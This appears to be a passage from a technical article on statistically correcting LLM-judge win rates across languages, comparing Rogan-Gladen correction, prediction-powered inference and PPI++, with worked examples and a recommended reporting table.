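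Correction helps most when the judge's errors are one-sided. In the Dutch example, it raises the typical error from 4.6 points to 7.2. The raw win rate is therefore closer to the truth on average, although it has a bias of 3 points and its confidence interval is misleading. For the judge that favours long answers, correction reduces the typical error from about 20 points to 13, but using 100 human labels without the judge would give a typical error of 5.

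### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Those labels are also direct evidence of the win rate, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them that way. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to model evaluation. The evaluator takes the judge's average on the pairs without human labels, then subtracts the judge's average error on the pairs with them:

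θ = judged win rate − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict),

where a verdict is 1 if it favours the policy and 0 otherwise. Suppose the judge gives the policy 57% of 200 unlabelled pairs. On another 100 pairs, the judge picks the policy 55 times and people pick it 59 times. The judge is 4 points too low on the labelled pairs, so the estimate is 61%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and decides how much to adjust it:

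θ = human win rate + λ × (judged win rate on unlabelled pairs − judged win rate on labelled pairs).

In the example, the judge's win rate is 2 points higher on the unlabelled pairs than on the labelled ones. This suggests that the policy did slightly worse than usual on the labelled pairs, and that the human figure of 59% should go up. The weight λ determines by how much. When λ is 1, the formula is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, it uses only the human labels. The λ that minimises the variance depends on the judge's quality. It is about 0.46 for the 85% judge in the example, which gives an estimate of 59.9%, and about 0.19 for the 65% judge.

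The 95% margins of error below are in percentage points, for 200 unlabelled pairs and 100 randomly chosen labelled ones. The true win rate is 60% for the first two judges and 50% for the third.

| Method | 85% judge | 65% judge | Judge that favours long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 14 | 39 | 26 |
| PPI | 10.2 | 13.4 | 11.8 |
| PPI++ | 7.9 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

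Only PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone for all three judges. With 100 human labels and the 85% judge, it is as precise as 147 human labels alone, but with the 65% judge it is only as precise as 106. Even an unlimited number of judged prompts would raise that 106 to only about 110. A judge that is poor in a language therefore saves almost no human labeling there, whichever formula the evaluator uses.

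*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is the most precise method possible without further assumptions. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes used for calibration. The 90% confidence intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

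PPI++ clearly did better than the other corrections, but the judges' verdicts on hundreds of other pairs seem to have added nothing useful. Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula, those votes alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The models were close, with true win rates between 45% and 52%, and J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The hypothetical Turkish judge's J of 0.30 is therefore not unusually low for close contests.

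Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because PPI can fail when the calibration pairs differ from the test pairs. Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7, and the policy's true win rate is 50%. The judge's win rate is then 60%, which is 10 points too high. If the calibration set comes from an older policy with a true win rate of 25%, the judge's win rate on that set is 20 points too high. PPI subtracts those 20 points and gives 40%. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%, because it needs only the two error rates to stay the same.

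This advantage matters if the evaluator has to reuse old labels. If people can label new pairs, the evaluator can draw a random sample from the test itself, with the same policy, baseline and language. The labelled and unlabelled pairs then differ only by chance, and PPI++ is the better choice.

Some evaluators only need to know whether the policy is better, not by how much. For such yes-or-no questions, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample and uses them in a significance test that limits the rate of false alarms.

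### Why English error rates do not carry over

English labels are the easiest to get, so an evaluator might measure q₁ and q₀ in English and use them for every language. Suppose the judge is right 85% of the time in English and 65% in Turkish, and the true Turkish win rate is 60%. The judged win rate is then 53%. Correcting it with the English rates gives 0.38 ÷ 0.70, or 54%, which removes only about 1 point of the 7-point error.

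Correcting a win rate with the judge's English error rates can also make it less accurate. Suppose the judge favours the policy's long answers in Turkish but not in English, and so gives an evenly matched policy a win rate of 70% in Turkish. The correction raises this to 79%, further from the true rate of 50%, because it treats the judge's errors as having shrunk a real lead when they created the lead.

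*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) analyses this problem for calibration data shared between models instead of languages, but the algebra is the same. Any mismatch in the judge's error rates causes a bias, which the correction then divides by J. In one test, judges marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33 points behind after both models were corrected with shared error rates, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

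There is good reason to expect such mismatches between languages. One of the English-trained judges that Zubiaga and colleagues tested correlated with reference grades at 0.84 in English, 0.77 in Spanish and 0.59 in Basque. Those grades are for single answers, so they don't give q₁ and q₀, but a judge whose agreement with the reference falls that much is unlikely to keep the same error rates. The preference for longer answers also varied by language in the data on twelve judges and seven languages, and such a bias makes q₁ and q₀ differ.

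Error rates can also vary within one language. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 0.74 for Claude Opus 4 versus Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Claude Opus 4 versus Qwen3-235B. Each estimate rests on only about 25 votes, so some of the difference is probably due to chance, but it would still be risky to apply one pair's error rates to another. Tuning can also change the error rates, for instance by making a policy's answers longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers and combining the results, though this leaves fewer labels for each estimate.

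Mehrabi and colleagues found that translating the instructions raised one judge's scores and lowered another's. A calibration set should therefore use the same judge, instructions, answer order and rule for ties as the evaluation.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes how to reuse old labels without assuming fixed error rates. The method takes the difference between each past model's human win rate and its win rate from a judge, and uses the spread of these differences to put an interval around a new model's win rate. On 73 models from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the 90% intervals contained the human win rate every time, with a median width of 6.7 points.

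That is narrow for a method that needs no new labels, but the method requires human win rates for dozens of models, which few languages have. It also assumes that the new model is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. A policy tuned against a reward model similar to the judge may break that assumption, because over-optimisation makes the judge overrate the policy more than it overrated earlier models.

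### Ties need a larger error table

With ties, there are three possible human verdicts and three possible judge verdicts, so two error rates are no longer enough. Lee and colleagues extend the correction by using a table of probabilities for every combination. This is a plausible table for a judge that rarely declares ties and a policy that writes longer answers:

| Judge's verdict | When people prefer the policy | When people see a tie | When people prefer the baseline |
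|---|---|---|---|
| Policy wins | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Tie | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Baseline wins | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.75 |

Each column adds up to 1, so the evaluator must estimate six numbers instead of two. If people's verdicts are 45% wins, 30% ties and 25% losses, the judge reports about 60% wins, 6.5% ties and 33.5% losses. The margin rises from 20 points to about 26, mostly because the judge turns ties into wins for the longer answers. Treating the table as a matrix and inverting it recovers the human shares from the judge's.

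The inversion is very unstable for a judge like this one, because the probability that it declares a tie rises only from 5% to 10% when people see a tie. In a test of 200 prompts, 13 judged ties imply that people would call 30% of the pairs equal, and 14 imply 40%. If the extra tie replaces a loss, the corrected margin also falls from about 20 points to 16. Uncertainty in the six estimated numbers adds further error.

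PPI handles ties more easily because the evaluator can apply the same formulas to the win-loss margin, scoring each verdict as 1, 0 or −1, without inverting a table. Dropping the ties would let the evaluator use the two-rate formula again, but people and the judge declare ties on different pairs, so the result would describe only the pairs on which both chose a winner.

### What a multilingual win-rate report should contain

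Few published studies contain the information needed for these corrections. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found that 23 of its 33 papers checked the judge against human or other trusted labels. According to its detailed list, 15 of those papers checked the judge in every language where they used it, three checked some of the languages, two checked only English, and three did not specify which languages their figures covered. Most of the checks produced a correlation or an overall agreement rate, neither of which is enough to calculate q₁ and q₀.

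Ten of the 33 papers used a GPT model as the only judge. One applied GPT-4o to 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá, and treated its preferences as the correct labels. Another translated an English test into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement of about 85% with people in English as evidence that its Arabic verdicts were sound. Low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight papers, six of which focused mainly on South Asia. None of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

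The survey recommends validating the judge in each language and having people evaluate at least a small part of the data. Its checklist includes confidence estimates in every language, results from more than one judge, and a description of the human evaluators, including their language competence and how the researchers handled disagreement. The handling of disagreement affects what the corrected win rate estimates. If each label is one person's vote, it estimates the policy's share of individual votes, but if each label is the majority verdict of three people, it estimates how often the policy would win a majority, which is usually further from 50%.

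The survey also recommends using other metrics where they work. For a win-rate report, these could include an answer key for factual questions and a check that answers are in the right language. The survey warns that linguistic and cultural competence can differ, so a calibration set made only of translated general questions can't validate a judge for questions about local customs.

The checklist asks whether researchers validated the judge, but not for its two error rates. Fiedler does ask for them, with confidence intervals, along with the size and source of the calibration set and the method of correction. For the Dutch and Turkish examples, with 100 labelled pairs in each language, the core of such a report might look like this:

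| Item | Dutch | Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs judged without human labels | 200 | 200 |
| Judged win rate on those pairs | 57% | 53% |
| Random pairs labelled by speakers | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity, q₁ | 0.85 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.12 |
| Specificity, q₀ | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.65 ± 0.15 |
| Win rate from human labels alone | 60% ± 10 | 60% ± 10 |
| Win rate corrected with PPI++ | 60% ± 8 | 60% ± 9 |

The 4-point gap between the judged win rates is not evidence of a difference between the languages. The corrected results could not establish a small difference either, because the margin of error for the gap is about 12 points if the errors in the two languages are independent. An evaluator can compare languages more precisely by having people label the same questions in each language and keeping the versions of a question together when resampling.

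Collecting 100 human labels in each of 23 languages takes 2,300 verdicts for one policy and one baseline. If the budget is smaller, it makes sense to label fewer languages properly, because ten labels per language would leave a margin of error of about 30 points. The evaluator could start with the languages where swapping the order of the two responses changes the most verdicts, since a calibration set is most likely to reveal a serious problem there. For languages without human labels, the report should give the raw win rate, name the judge, and state that no speakers have checked its verdicts. Correcting the win rate with another language's error rates would only make it look more reliable.
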